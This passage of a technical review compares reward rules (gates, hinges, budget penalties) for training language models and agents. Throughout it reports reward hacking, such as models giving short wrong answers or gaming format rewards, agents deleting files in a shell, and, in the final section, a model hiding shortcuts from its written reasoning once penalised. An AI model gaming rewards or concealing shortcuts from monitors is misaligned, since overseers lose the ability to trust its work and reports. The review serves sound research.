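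This happens only because the group also contains shorter correct answers. A reward of 0.20 would be above the mean if every other answer scored zero. The wrong answers in the example have an advantage of about −0.85, so training still reduces their probability more.

To avoid the problem, Li, Chen and colleagues compare lengths only among correct answers. Each correct answer gets a positive weight, which is larger for shorter answers, so a long correct answer is reinforced less than a short one but never discouraged. On a 7-billion-parameter model, this cut the average length from 3,053 tokens to 1,502 and lowered accuracy by 2.6%. An earlier length penalty cut the average from 2,975 to 1,841 and lowered accuracy by 7.1%. Each comparison is with the same method without a length reward.

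*GDEPO* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to train a model that writes formal mathematical proofs. When the model rarely solves a problem, the proof checker's verdict determines the sign of the advantage, and secondary rewards for brevity and lack of repetition determine its size. On PutnamBench, a set of 644 university-level problems, the model solved 27 after training on correctness alone, 24 after ordinary GRPO with the secondary rewards added, and 31 with the new rule. Compared with training on correctness alone, the new rule made proof attempts about 5% shorter, and ordinary GRPO with the secondary rewards made them 13% shorter.

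The rule is weaker than its description suggests, because the formula gives an advantage of zero to a correct proof with the lowest secondary score in its group. If the only correct proof is also the longest and most repetitive attempt, the model learns nothing from it directly.

### What a gate does

A gate is a rule that pays one reward only if another condition holds, usually success on the primary objective. For correctness and brevity, a simple gate is

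> reward = 1 + weight × (1 if short, 0 if long) for a correct answer, and 0 for a wrong one

The table compares the gate with three other rules. The gate has a weight of 1, and its reward and the plain sum are both divided by 2 so that every rule has a maximum of 1.

| Answer | Sum | 0.9 × correct + 0.1 × short | Both required | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short and wrong | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
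| Long and correct | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Short and correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A gate and a hinge penalty both count the secondary metric only some of the time. A hinge ignores the metric once it is good enough, regardless of the primary objective, while a gate ignores it when the primary objective has failed. A hinge penalty on length therefore still scores a short wrong answer above a long wrong one, while a gate scores them equally. A gate also gives a bonus for improving the secondary metric, which a hinge never does.

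The ungated brevity reward is equivalent to a conditional penalty. Adding 1 to the reward for answers under 200 tokens differs only by a constant from subtracting 1 for answers of 200 tokens or more, and GRPO removes that constant when it subtracts the group mean. The experiments below therefore also test a step penalty on length, with a limit that the untrained model usually breaks.

### Gating a length reward

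Liu, Dong and colleagues (*GDPO*, 2026) trained three models (DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct) on about 40,000 competition-level mathematics problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and an answer of at most 4,000 tokens earned another 1. They compared GRPO with their method, GDPO, which normalises each reward separately within the group of answers before adding them. GRPO gives two answers with total rewards of 0 and 1 the same advantages as two with 0 and 2, whereas GDPO preserves the difference between these cases.

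In the smallest model, both methods reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while correctness dropped. Liu and colleagues then tried lower weights for length on the 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows that model's results on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest. Before this training, the model scored 55.4%, and 85.6% of its answers exceeded 4,000 tokens.

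| Length weight | GRPO: accuracy (overlong) | GDPO: accuracy (overlong) | GRPO with gate | GDPO with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) | 53.3% (29.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |
| 0.75 | 51.2% (2.5%) | 54.4% (1.5%) | 55.5% (38.3%) | 56.0% (31.9%) |
| 0.5 | 52.1% (2.3%) | 53.8% (0.8%) | 56.5% (43.8%) | 57.7% (32.1%) |
| 0.25 | 53.3% (4.9%) | 54.7% (3.9%) | 56.8% (51.2%) | 57.7% (32.8%) |

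Without a gate, cutting the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the model ran over the limit. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the length reward being much easier to earn, but the weights may also have been too high for longer answers to improve the total score. Adding the gate to GDPO at a weight of 1 raised accuracy by 4.6 points and the share of overlong answers by 12.1 points, a shadow price of 0.38 points of accuracy per point of overlong answers. Under the ungated sum, that trade improves the score only if the length weight is below about 0.38, so at 0.5 or more, keeping answers short scores higher. This is a rough estimate, because it uses test results instead of training rewards.

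The gate raised GDPO's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the gain is about one and a half problems. Average accuracy across all five test sets rose from 68.8% to 70.4%. The case for the gate is weaker under GRPO, where lowering the ungated weight to 0.25 gave the same AIME accuracy as the gate at a weight of 1, with 4.9% of answers overlong compared with 29.2% for the gate.

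### Why adding the rewards can fail

Li, Woo and colleagues analyse the problem with a small model of training. For each question, the agent can take a shortcut, make a real attempt, or do something that earns nothing. The two useful actions lead to these outcomes:

| Action | Both rewards | Secondary only | Primary only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | η | 1 − η | 0 | 0 |
| Real attempt | η | 0 | (1 − η) × ρ | (1 − η) × (1 − ρ) |

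η is the chance of satisfying both objectives at once, and ρ is the chance that a real attempt otherwise succeeds. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, a real attempt is correct 91% of the time and the shortcut only 10%. But the shortcut always earns the secondary reward, so its expected total reward is 1.1, compared with 1.01 for a real attempt.

The paper's first theorem covers symmetric rules, which treat the two rewards alike. The rule must also give a higher score for earning one reward than for earning neither, and at least as high a score for earning both as for earning one. Under such a rule, if η and ρ are below 1, GRPO's average update eventually makes the agent choose the shortcut every time, whatever policy it starts from.

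The proof pairs the outcomes of the shortcut with those of the real attempt. With probability η, both earn both rewards. Otherwise, the shortcut always earns one reward, while the real attempt earns one with probability ρ and nothing the rest of the time. The shortcut therefore never earns less and sometimes earns more. Since an answer's advantage rises with its own reward, the shortcut has the higher average advantage in any group. The useless action disappears first, and then the shortcut displaces the real attempt. In a simulation that began with real attempts at 45% and shortcuts at 5%, real attempts became more common at first, but the shortcut reached 99% after about 10,000 updates.

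The main fault is in the summed reward, not in GRPO. A rule that rewards a short wrong answer as much as a long correct one itself favours the shortcut. If the designer values the secondary reward at less than ρ times the primary one, the sum is hackable in the formal sense, and training ends at the wrong policy. If the designer values it at more than that, the shortcut is the better policy for the designer too. The theorem also implies that starting from a good policy gives no lasting protection against the shortcut.

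### Trust-anchored gating

The proposed remedy, trust-anchored gating (TAG), has two parts. The first chooses which reward to treat as primary. It trains the model briefly on each reward alone and picks the one that moves the model least from its original behaviour, on the theory that shortcuts are usually things the original model almost never did. This picked correctness in every experiment, and a designer who already knows which objective comes first can skip it. The second part is the gate:

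> reward = primary × (1 + λ × secondary) / (1 + λ)

A second theorem shows the opposite result for this reward. For any positive λ and ρ, and again with η below 1, the average update leads to the real attempt from every starting policy. An answer that fails the primary check gets the lowest possible reward, so its advantage is never positive.

The freedom to choose any λ depends on the assumption that a shortcut and a real attempt are equally likely to earn both rewards. Suppose instead that a quick method is always short and is correct 30% of the time, while a careful method is always long and is correct 50% of the time. With λ = 1, the quick method scores 0.30 and the careful one 0.25, so the gate gives the less accurate method the higher reward. This happens whenever the quick method's success rate is more than 1/(1 + λ) of the careful method's. λ therefore still controls the trade-off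 between brevity and correctness, and must be chosen as carefully as any other weight.

The experiments used hard mathematics problems, with a reward for answers under 200 tokens and a limit of 512 tokens per answer. The table gives pass@4, the share of problems the model solves in at least one of four attempts, and the average answer length in tokens. "Adjusted weight" refers to the Lagrangian method.

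| Training reward | Qwen3-1.7B: pass@4 | Length | Qwen3-4B: pass@4 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.140 | 479 | 0.076 | 497 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 328 | 0.634 | 310 |
| Sum | 0.138 | 9 | 0.220 | 9 |
| 0.9 × correct + 0.1 × short | 0.202 | 40 | 0.213 | 9 |
| Both required | 0.142 | 9 | 0.219 | 9 |
| Adjusted weight | 0.140 | 9 | 0.222 | 9 |
| TAG, λ = 1 | 0.453 | 220 | 0.581 | 175 |

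On Qwen3-4B, TAG scored 0.581, compared with 0.220 for the sum. Its answers were 44% shorter than those of the model trained only for correctness, but its pass@4 was 5 points lower. The original models score poorly partly because they often reach the 512-token limit, which is why a model that only guesses can match or beat them.

After TAG training, 39% of Qwen3-1.7B's answers were short and wrong, compared with about 7% after training for correctness alone, even though TAG gives such answers no reward. The model had apparently learned to write less whether or not its answer was correct.

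Programming gave a similar result. Li, Woo and colleagues added a reward for programs that run in under 60 milliseconds. Qwen3-4B's pass@4 fell to 0.350 when this reward was summed with the one for correctness. TAG kept pass@4 at 0.595, about the same as rewarding correctness alone, and made the programs somewhat faster.

Adding the rewards together did less damage in some other tests. A 30-billion-parameter model with a higher limit of 512 tokens reached an accuracy of 0.579 when trained on the sum, 0.663 with TAG and 0.708 with correctness alone. Two Llama models still reached accuracies between 0.55 and 0.62 under several ungated rules, because they learned to reason within the short limit.

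### Why a lower weight may not help

A weight of 0.1 on brevity and 0.9 on correctness did not prevent the collapse on either Qwen model. Li, Woo and colleagues also tested a deliberately faulty reward for negative final answers, although only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer. On Qwen3-1.7B, they gave this reward weights from 0.1 to 0.5. Lower weights delayed the rise in negative answers, but their share was nearly 100% by the end of every run. But on Qwen3-4B, a weight of 0.1 kept pass@4 at 0.616 and negative answers at 4%, about the same as with the correctness reward alone.

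This happens because normalisation divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a group has eight wrong answers, two of them short. The short ones receive a reward equal to the secondary weight, and the others receive nothing. After normalisation, each short answer has an advantage of 1.73 whether the weight is 0.5 or 0.001. If each answer has a 5% chance of being correct, about two-thirds of groups of eight contain no correct answer, and the weight has no effect in those groups.

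The same cancellation applies to a hinge. If every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only by weight × excess length, and normalisation removes the weight. The earlier calculations of the required weight assume that the optimiser follows the expected total reward, which GRPO does not do in these groups. In the two-action model with η = 0 and ρ = 0.3, an optimiser that follows the expected total avoids the shortcut if the secondary weight is less than 0.3 times the primary weight. GRPO needs a ratio below 0.21 when it starts from a good policy, and it chooses the shortcut even at 0.001 when it starts from a poor one.

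A designer could restore the weight's effect by not dividing by the standard deviation. That variant also collapsed in Li, Woo and colleagues' experiments, but they tested it only with equal weights, so the result does not show whether a low weight would have worked. When Liu and colleagues used the same variant to train a model to call software tools, the model never learned the required output format.

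### A constraint on the wrong quantity

The adjusted-weight runs ended in the same 9-token answers as the sum. The limit in these runs applied to the secondary metric, brevity, and required at least half the answers to be short. The weight on brevity rose while fewer than half were short and fell once more than half were.

As designed, the weight fell to zero within about twenty steps once most answers were short, and the rest of training rewarded only correctness. The model still did not recover. A likely reason is that it had stopped writing longer answers, so each group contained only guesses and GRPO had no worked solution to reinforce. The normalisation may have made this worse, because in groups with no correct answer, a falling weight keeps its full effect until it reaches exactly zero.

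A penalty can therefore do lasting damage even if it is zero by the end of training. A limit on length also protects only length, not correctness. To protect correctness, the designer could instead minimise length subject to a minimum accuracy, which the study did not try. The adjusted-weight runs with the negative-answer reward are weaker evidence, because their limit required half the answers to be negative when only about 5% should be. No model could meet that limit without giving many wrong answers.

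The rule that rewards only answers that are both correct and short failed for a different reason. It gives no reward for long correct answers, so at first the model can earn reward mainly through lucky short guesses. A gate therefore has to reward primary success even when the secondary objective isn't met.

### When primary success is rare

If every answer in a group is wrong, a gate gives them all a reward of zero, and so an advantage of zero. This removes the incentive to give short wrong answers, but the model also learns nothing from the question. At a success rate of 2%, this would happen in about 85% of groups of eight. TAG's theorem guarantees only eventual success. In one calculation with a low ρ and a starting policy that favoured the shortcut, the probability of a real attempt took 1.2 million updates to reach 99%.

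When every proof in a group is wrong, Yan and colleagues sample again, up to a set number of rounds, until the model finds a correct one. If it does, they can also train on that group several times. With resampling alone, the model solved 36 PutnamBench problems, compared with 27 for ordinary GRPO with a correctness reward, although the resampling run's training set contained a larger share of hard problems. Adding the extra updates and the sign rule raised the number to 46. The extra sampling and updates require more computation on the problems where each attempt is least likely to succeed.

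### When the primary check is wrong

A gate relies on the primary check to decide which answers deserve any reward, so errors in that check do more harm. Suppose a checker accepts a wrong one-line answer. Training on correctness alone gives that answer the same reward as a long correct one. A gate with a weight of 1 gives it twice the reward of the long correct one, because it is also short.

TAG does not test for this when it chooses the primary reward. It measures how far each reward moves the model, and Li, Woo and colleagues acknowledge that a small movement does not guarantee that the reward agrees with the true objective. For example, a checker that accepts a common mistake might move the model very little.

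Their experiments used relatively strong checks, comparing mathematical answers with stored solutions and running programs against tests. But comparing final answers cannot distinguish a solution from a lucky guess. Yan and colleagues used a proof checker, which is stricter because it verifies the whole argument, but few tasks outside formal mathematics have such a check.

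## Language-model experiments: penalties that start at a threshold

Developers cannot formally verify whether an answer is harmful, so they usually train a second model to score harm and use its scores in training. A conditional penalty on harm therefore starts when that model's score crosses a set limit.

### A limit on harmful answers

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* modifies Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits a model's average harm score with an adjusted weight. It replaces that weight with a fixed hinge penalty on the same average, and also replaces the model that scores harm. The old scorer was trained partly on pairs of answers in which one was labelled more harmful, so a harmless answer could get an unsafe score just because the other was even milder. The new scorer is a classifier trained on answers that people labelled safe or unsafe, and it gives scores from 0 to 1. In a test, the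 old scorer flagged all 534 unsafe answers but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. The new scorer missed 8 unsafe answers and flagged 22 safe ones.

The researchers trained a model with each combination of the two changes to separate their effects, and had people judge the answers. The table gives the share of answers judged safe, with the share judged both safe and helpful in brackets.

| Harm scorer | Adjusted weight | Fixed hinge |
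|---|---|---|
| Old | 64.0% (59.2%) | 70.3% (63.0%) |
| New | 75.3% (65.6%) | 93.6% (90.3%) |

The hinge added 6 points of safety with the old scorer and 18 with the new one. A likely reason is that the old scorer flagged nearly everything, so the average seldom fell to the limit and the hinge acted like a penalty that always applies. The test prompts came from the same collection as the new scorer's training data, which probably favours the new scorer.

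The word "certifiable" refers to a theorem. If the reward never exceeds R and the weight is at least R/ε, the best policy under the penalty has an average harm score no more than ε above the limit and earns at least as much reward as the best policy under a hard limit. The proof is that any policy further over the limit would have a total (reward minus penalty) below R − (R/ε) × ε = 0, while the best compliant policy has a total of at least 0 if rewards are never negative. If rewards can be as low as −R, the weight has to be twice as large.

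The guarantee is loose at practical weights. With rewards between 0 and 10, guaranteeing that the average stays within 0.01 of the limit requires a weight of 1,000. A weight of 30 guarantees only that the average stays within 0.33 of the limit, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers chose their weight by experiment, without using R. At a weight of 30, every answer scored as safe, but many became much less helpful. The drop in helpfulness may come from noise in the estimated average, which a heavier weight amplifies.

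The theorem also covers only the scorer's verdicts. Of 1,000 answers from the trained model, the scorer passed 898, and people judged 56 of those unsafe. As with the faulty fuel gauge, a higher weight would not help. Training does not seem to have made the scorer less reliable, though. People judged 9% of the answers it passed from the older Safe RLHF model unsafe, compared with 6% from the new one. The comparison is rough, because the older model probably gave more unsafe answers overall.

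The new model's advantage also looks smaller when people judge the answers. On 120 jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around a model's safeguards), the new scorer rated 106 of the new model's answers safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's. When people compared the two models' answers to 1,172 prompts, including jailbreaks, they preferred the new model on harmlessness about 59% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

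A developer can also use the hinge after training, by generating several answers, penalising each answer's reward according to its harm score, and choosing the answer with the highest result. If at least one candidate meets the limit, the theorem then covers the chosen answer and not just an average, though this guarantee also depends on the scorer's accuracy. With 10 candidates for each of 80 prompts, an expert judged 76 of the new model's chosen answers safe, compared with 49 for Safe RLHF.

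### A limit on the reward itself

Besides using a threshold to limit harm, a designer can apply one to a score that training is meant to raise, if the score stops tracking quality beyond some level.

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested this with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which they trained to continue everyday conversations. Two scores compared each reply with a reference reply. METEOR measured how closely the wording matched, and the other score measured whether both replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. As a stand-in for true quality, the researchers averaged several other measures of wording and variety.

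They call the level beyond which a score stops being useful its proxy point. To find it, they trained models on one score at a time and plotted quality against that score. Quality rose and then fell, and the proxy point was the score at which quality peaked.

This method can mislead when the scores are correlated. Suppose quality is 10 − (a − 4)² − (b − 2)², where a and b are the two scores. The best combination is a = 4 and b = 2. But if training on either score alone raises both equally, quality in each run is 10 − (a − 4)² − (a − 2)², which peaks at a = 3. The designer would set both proxy points at 3, where quality is 8 instead of 10. Quality falls past 3 because the harm from raising b outweighs the benefit of raising a.

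Moskovitz and colleagues therefore fitted a surface that predicts quality from both scores together, and took its highest point. Training towards that joint point worked better than training towards the two separate ones. Their best objective was

> stay as close as possible to the original model, subject to each score = its proxy point

An adjusted weight enforces each equation. The weight can become negative, so training pushes a score back down after it overshoots. A one-sided version required each score only to reach its proxy point, much like a hinge penalty on the shortfall. It did nearly as well, but the intent score rose past its proxy point. A version that kept maximising both scores below a cap did worse, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

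The two better versions also beat fixed weights on the scores, even though the researchers had tuned those weights over as many preliminary runs as they used to find the proxy points. The threshold had a clear advantage here because pushing the scores further was harmful, not just unnecessary. But thresholds set 10% too low made quality level off early, and those set 10% too high allowed the overoptimisation they were meant to prevent.

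All of this requires some access to the true measure of quality. To reduce the work involved, the researchers also tried a search that adjusted the thresholds during a single training run, with occasional quality checks. The search performed well, but the range of workable thresholds was small, so it may have started close to a good answer. The study used only two scores and a small model, GPT-2, so it shows that the approach can work but provides little evidence about large models with many scores.

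Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, object that methods like this keep the policy too close to the original model. They argue that answers should instead be kept close to the data that trained the reward model. In their experiments, the reward model agreed with a stronger reference model on 76% of comparisons when every token in the answer was plausible under that data, and on 58% otherwise. Their method gives the lowest possible value to tokens that the data do not support and leaves the rest unchanged, so it is also a threshold penalty on unfamiliarity. They report that it outperformed the methods they compared it with.

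### Penalising forbidden actions

An agent that makes phone calls or runs commands can reach the right result by unacceptable means, such as calling a customer outside business hours. A reward for the result alone won't discourage this, and may encourage it if breaking the rule is quicker. *RLVP* adds a signal for each action:

> −λ for a forbidden action, +β for a required one, and 0 otherwise

A program checks the model's actions against written rules, so the reference level is zero violations and permitted actions incur no penalty. Training normalises this penalty separately from the reward for the result and applies it to the tokens of the action that broke the rule.

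The most realistic test used TerminalBench, in which a model types commands into a real computer shell. A 4-billion-parameter model trained only on results averaged 3.71 destructive actions per episode, such as deleting files it should have kept. Training with the penalty reduced that to 0.66. Productive actions rose from about 4 to 13 per episode, so the model wasn't simply doing less. Credits for good actions may explain part of that rise, as the paper acknowledges for a related test on software repair.

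The model completed only 12% of tasks without the penalty and 10% with it, a difference well within the variation between runs. These success rates are too low to tell whether the penalty would hinder a more capable agent. On simpler administration and customer-service tasks, penalised models kept a high success rate and followed the rules in nearly every episode, while models trained only on results broke them in nearly every episode.

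The paper's four design rules include penalising only specific, checkable actions, never penalising a lack of progress, and keeping the reward for the result as the main incentive. In an experiment on formal proofs, penalising failed proof steps without rewarding finished proofs reduced success to almost zero in all three runs, which is another example of the inaction trap. Signals without a penalty did not cause this collapse.

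The paper also advises pairing each penalty with a credit for the correct alternative, so that the agent learns what to do instead. The credit does not reliably fix a badly chosen penalty. When the researchers paired the penalty for failed proof steps with a credit, one run reached full success, but the other two still collapsed.

The last rule is that the agent must be able to discover the correct behaviour but not fake it. In one task, the agent had to request access before writing to a protected file. The untrained model never did so, which left no requests for a reward to reinforce. A single scripted demonstration brought success to 100%. To show the risk of a target that is easier to fake, the researchers replaced the written rules with the model's own judgement of whether it had broken them. This judge caught every violation, and only about 6% of those it flagged were false. Even so,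 violations stayed at about 0.94 per episode, compared with 0.38 under the written rules. Average success was zero with the judge and 33% with the written rules, though the spread suggests that the 33% came from one run that succeeded fully and two that failed.

Even accurate rules can cause inaction if they have little to do with the task. On a simulated airline help desk, general rules, such as confirming before making a change, led the agent to stop making risky changes altogether. Rules taken from the airline's own procedures, such as looking up a reservation before modifying it, did not cause this. But on average the agent did no better with them than when it was rewarded for results alone, because the hard part was working out which change the customer wanted.

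### Keeping agents within a budget

Spending differs from a forbidden action because some of it is necessary. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) compared ten ways of teaching an agent to stay within a stated budget. They trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, mainly on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps. The budget limited steps, app calls or tokens, and the agent could see how much remained.

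In the table, R is 1 for a solved task and 0 for a failure, and s is spending divided by the budget. σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at zero. The middle columns give the reward for a solved task at three levels of spending. The last column gives the gap, in percentage points, between each method's rate of success within budget and the best method's, averaged over eight experiments.

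| Method | Formula | Half the budget | 20% over | Twice the budget | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-Cost | R − min(1, s/2) | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0 | 3.75 |
| Sigmoid | R − σ(2(s − 1)) | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 4.31 |
| Linear-Mag | R − ½ × min(1, max(0, s − 1)) | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 14.01 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | R + 1 − 2σ(2 × max(0, s − 1)) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 3.82 |
| Gate | R if s ≤ 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
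| Gate-Neg | R if s ≤ 1, otherwise −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Dual | Linear-Mag, minus a price if s > 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 2.92 |

Linear-Cost and Sigmoid penalise spending from the first action, while the others penalise it only beyond the budget. Dual adjusts a separate penalty weight for each budget, raising it when more than 5% of episodes exceed that budget. In the table, this weight is at its maximum of 0.5.

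All of these methods except Linear-Mag and Gate-Neg finished within 1.4 points of each other. Most comparisons use one training run per method, so the methods' ranking could easily change. The averages show little sign that penalising the model from its first action discourages useful actions.

Gate-Neg generally kept agents within budget most often, but it lowered their success rate somewhat. It ranks a failure within budget above a success slightly over budget, so an agent may give up as it nears the limit, which is a milder form of the inaction trap.

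When agents exceeded the budget under Gate or Gate-Neg, they usually did so by relatively little, although neither method penalises a larger excess more heavily. Unlike the step penalty in the delivery example, Gate cancels the whole reward for an over-budget success, so an agent that has exceeded the budget gains nothing by continuing.

Gate rewards success only if the agent also stays within budget. A similar rule failed in the short-answer experiments, where models rewarded only for answers that were both correct and short learned to guess. Gate's budgets were probably easier to meet. Lamb and colleagues based them on what an agent trained only for success used, from its lowest-usage episodes to its higher-usage ones, so some successes within budget were likely from early on.

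A hard cutoff, which ended each training episode at the budget, scored an average of 7.56 points lower than Gate, which let the agent continue past the budget but then gave no reward. The researchers suggest that the agent learns from the extra steps, because training makes those steps less likely when another attempt succeeds within budget.

Agents trained with budget-based rewards also made more app calls per step when they had fewer steps available. Those trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual made about 1.9 calls per step with a budget of 10 steps, and about 1.5 or 1.6 with a budget of 32. An agent trained only for success made about one call per step whatever its budget.

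### Why the plain hinge did badly

Linear-Mag is the closest of these methods to a standard hinge penalty, and it had by far the largest gap, at 14.01 points. Its weight was too low for the goal. Going 20% over budget incurs a penalty of 0.1, so it increases the expected reward whenever it raises the chance of solving the task by more than 10 percentage points, even though over-budget successes count for nothing in the evaluation. Sigmoid-Gate's penalty starts at the same point but has twice the slope and twice the maximum, and its gap was 3.82 points.

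Linear-Cost has the same slope as Linear-Mag past the budget, yet its gap was only 3.75 points. The two penalties differ by a constant there, so they give identical training signals when every attempt in a group exceeds the budget. The signals differ when some attempts finish within budget. If one attempt solves the task with half the budget and another with 130% of it, their penalties differ by 0.40 under Linear-Cost but only 0.15 under Linear-Mag. Linear-Cost also still rewards using less of the budget when every attempt is within it, which builds up a margin against exceeding it on harder tasks.

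An unconditional penalty is not always useful, however. When *RLVP* added a small penalty for every step to a sequence of file-handling tasks, the agent learned more slowly. The agent had rules to follow but no budget to meet, so saving steps had no value in itself.

Linear-Mag is adapted from an overlong-answer penalty in DAPO, a method for training models on long mathematical reasoning. As Lamb and colleagues describe it, DAPO sets a maximum answer length and a window just below it. The penalty is zero up to the start of the window, then rises linearly to 1 at the maximum. With a maximum of 10,000 tokens and a window of 2,000, an answer of 8,000 tokens has no penalty and one of 9,000 has a penalty of 0.5. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so an overlong correct answer still scores higher than a short wrong one.

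DAPO's penalty therefore starts before the limit and is at full strength when the answer reaches it. Linear-Mag's penalty starts at the budget and reaches full strength only at twice the budget. This removes the safety margin, which may explain much of Linear-Mag's poor result. None of the ten methods used a penalty that rose from 80% to 100% of the budget, which would have kept the margin and left most of the budget unpenalised.

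## Reports from training runs and product tests

Researchers designed the experiments above to compare reward rules. Developers also report problems they met while building a system, often from a single run in which several things had changed. These reports are weaker evidence about causes, but they show failures that nobody set out to produce.

### A search agent that neglected its answers

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. After rewards for correctness alone had brought only limited progress, Verma switched to a weighted sum of five parts:

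> reward = F1 + a × grounding − b × searches − c × repeated queries − d × malformed calls

F1 measures the overlap between the words of the agent's answer and those of the stored answer, from 0 to 1. Grounding measures how much of the answer's wording appears in the passages the agent retrieved, so a wrong answer could earn the full grounding reward.

At about step 500 of training, the agent's answers matched the stored ones exactly on 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000 its training score had risen to about 0.50 and its grounding to about 88%, but exact matches had dropped to 19.9%. At step 1,302 training collapsed, with answers reaching the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

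Verma dates the split between reward and accuracy to step 1,302, but in these figures it occurs before step 1,000. Verma also writes that the agent learned to search a lot, but the book's timeline lists about one query per question at step 1,000. One query fits the formula better, because every search lowered the reward. The agent probably searched once and answered in words from the results.

The repair was a gate on the four secondary terms:

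> reward = F1 + g × (weighted sum of the secondary terms), with g = F1 × σ(F1)

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the budget experiments. The table shows how far the gate opens and the resulting reward for three illustrative values of the secondary sum.

| F1 | Gate g | Reward if the secondary sum is 1 | If it is 0 | If it is −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.30 | −0.04 |
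| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.50 | −0.12 |
| 0.7 | 0.47 | 1.17 | 0.70 | −0.24 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.73 | 1 | −0.46 |

A completely wrong answer now gets no reward for grounding. But a partly right answer with an F1 of 0.7 and a secondary sum of 1 still scores higher than a perfect answer with a secondary sum of 0, so the agent can trade some correctness for good behaviour.

The gate also applies to the penalties, so an agent that answers wrongly is not penalised for wasted searches or malformed calls. If the penalties are large, as in the last column, a correct answer scores worse than a wrong one. To prevent this, the designer has to keep the secondary sum above about −1.37, or leave the penalties outside the gate.

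The advantage of this gate over an all-or-nothing one is that it gives partial credit, so two imperfect answers can still receive different rewards. Verma prefers it partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but methods like GRPO use only the reward's value and never differentiate it.

Verma warns that a gate fixes reward hacking but doesn't help when a model rarely succeeds early in training, because the gate stays shut if F1 is close to zero in almost every attempt. In that case, the book recommends training on worked examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier questions.

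Other runs in the book weaken the case that the missing gate caused the collapse. A later run with the linear sum did not collapse, although it performed worse than the gated one. This later run apparently used Clip-Cov, a technique for controlling how quickly the model's choices narrow during training. Verma therefore credits the gate with improving learning, not with preventing collapse. A run that dropped the secondary rewards and rewarded only F1 also collapsed, and its agent made far too many searches before Verma stopped it at around step 600.

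The accuracy figures are uncertain too. Two evaluations of the same later agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, a larger difference than the fall from 26.8% to 19.9%. The fall is still informative if Verma measured both points in the same way, but the case is best treated as an illustration, since the controlled tests of gates are stronger evidence of this failure.

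One of the agent's largest improvements came from raising a hard limit on turns per question to four, which increased accuracy by about 15 percentage points on questions that needed several searches. The old limit had a high shadow price, and changing the reward would not have removed the limit.

### A format reward in medical search

Lin, Liang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) ran into a simpler version of the same problem in *QuarkMedSearch*, where they trained a 30-billion-parameter model to answer difficult Chinese medical questions by searching the web. When they added a small reward for correct formatting to the reward for a correct answer, the format score climbed steadily while correctness fluctuated without improving. The agent had learned to force out an answer before it ran out of room, because even a wrong answer earned some reward if it was well formatted.

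They changed the reward to

> 1 if the answer is correct and well formatted, 0.8 if it is only correct, and 0 otherwise

Both scores then rose together. This gate is the one used in trust-anchored gating, with λ = 0.25. Good formatting can raise the reward for a correct answer by up to 25%, so an agent gains from trading accuracy for format only if it keeps more than 80% of its accuracy.

The original format reward was small, but this did not protect correctness. One likely reason is that GRPO, which Lin and colleagues used with eight attempts per question, gives a small format reward the same effect as a large one whenever all eight attempts are wrong.

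Lin and colleagues also took two steps that make a gated reward less likely to give zero to every attempt in a group, the situation Verma warns about. They first trained the model on successful searches, and they removed questions that were too hard or too easy from the reinforcement learning stage.

The comparison is more direct than Verma's because it plots the same two scores under both rewards. But it consists of training curves without repeated runs, and includes no final test score for the model trained on the sum. The whole reinforcement learning stage raised the score on the team's own benchmark from 52.2% to 55.7%, or about five more of its 140 questions, and that gain can't be credited to the gate alone. The gate also depends on another language model, which judged whether answers were correct.

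The agent did not need a separate reward for finishing. On a Chinese web-search test, the share of questions it completed within its limits rose from 67.6% to 72.5% during this stage, and it used fewer searches on the questions it got right.

### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

In both search agents, the secondary rewards were easier to earn than the main one. A penalty can also fail if the agent can avoid it by changing what the designer sees. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached a model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its answer.

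Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes an analysis of a small existing training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but the features of solutions that usually indicate reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

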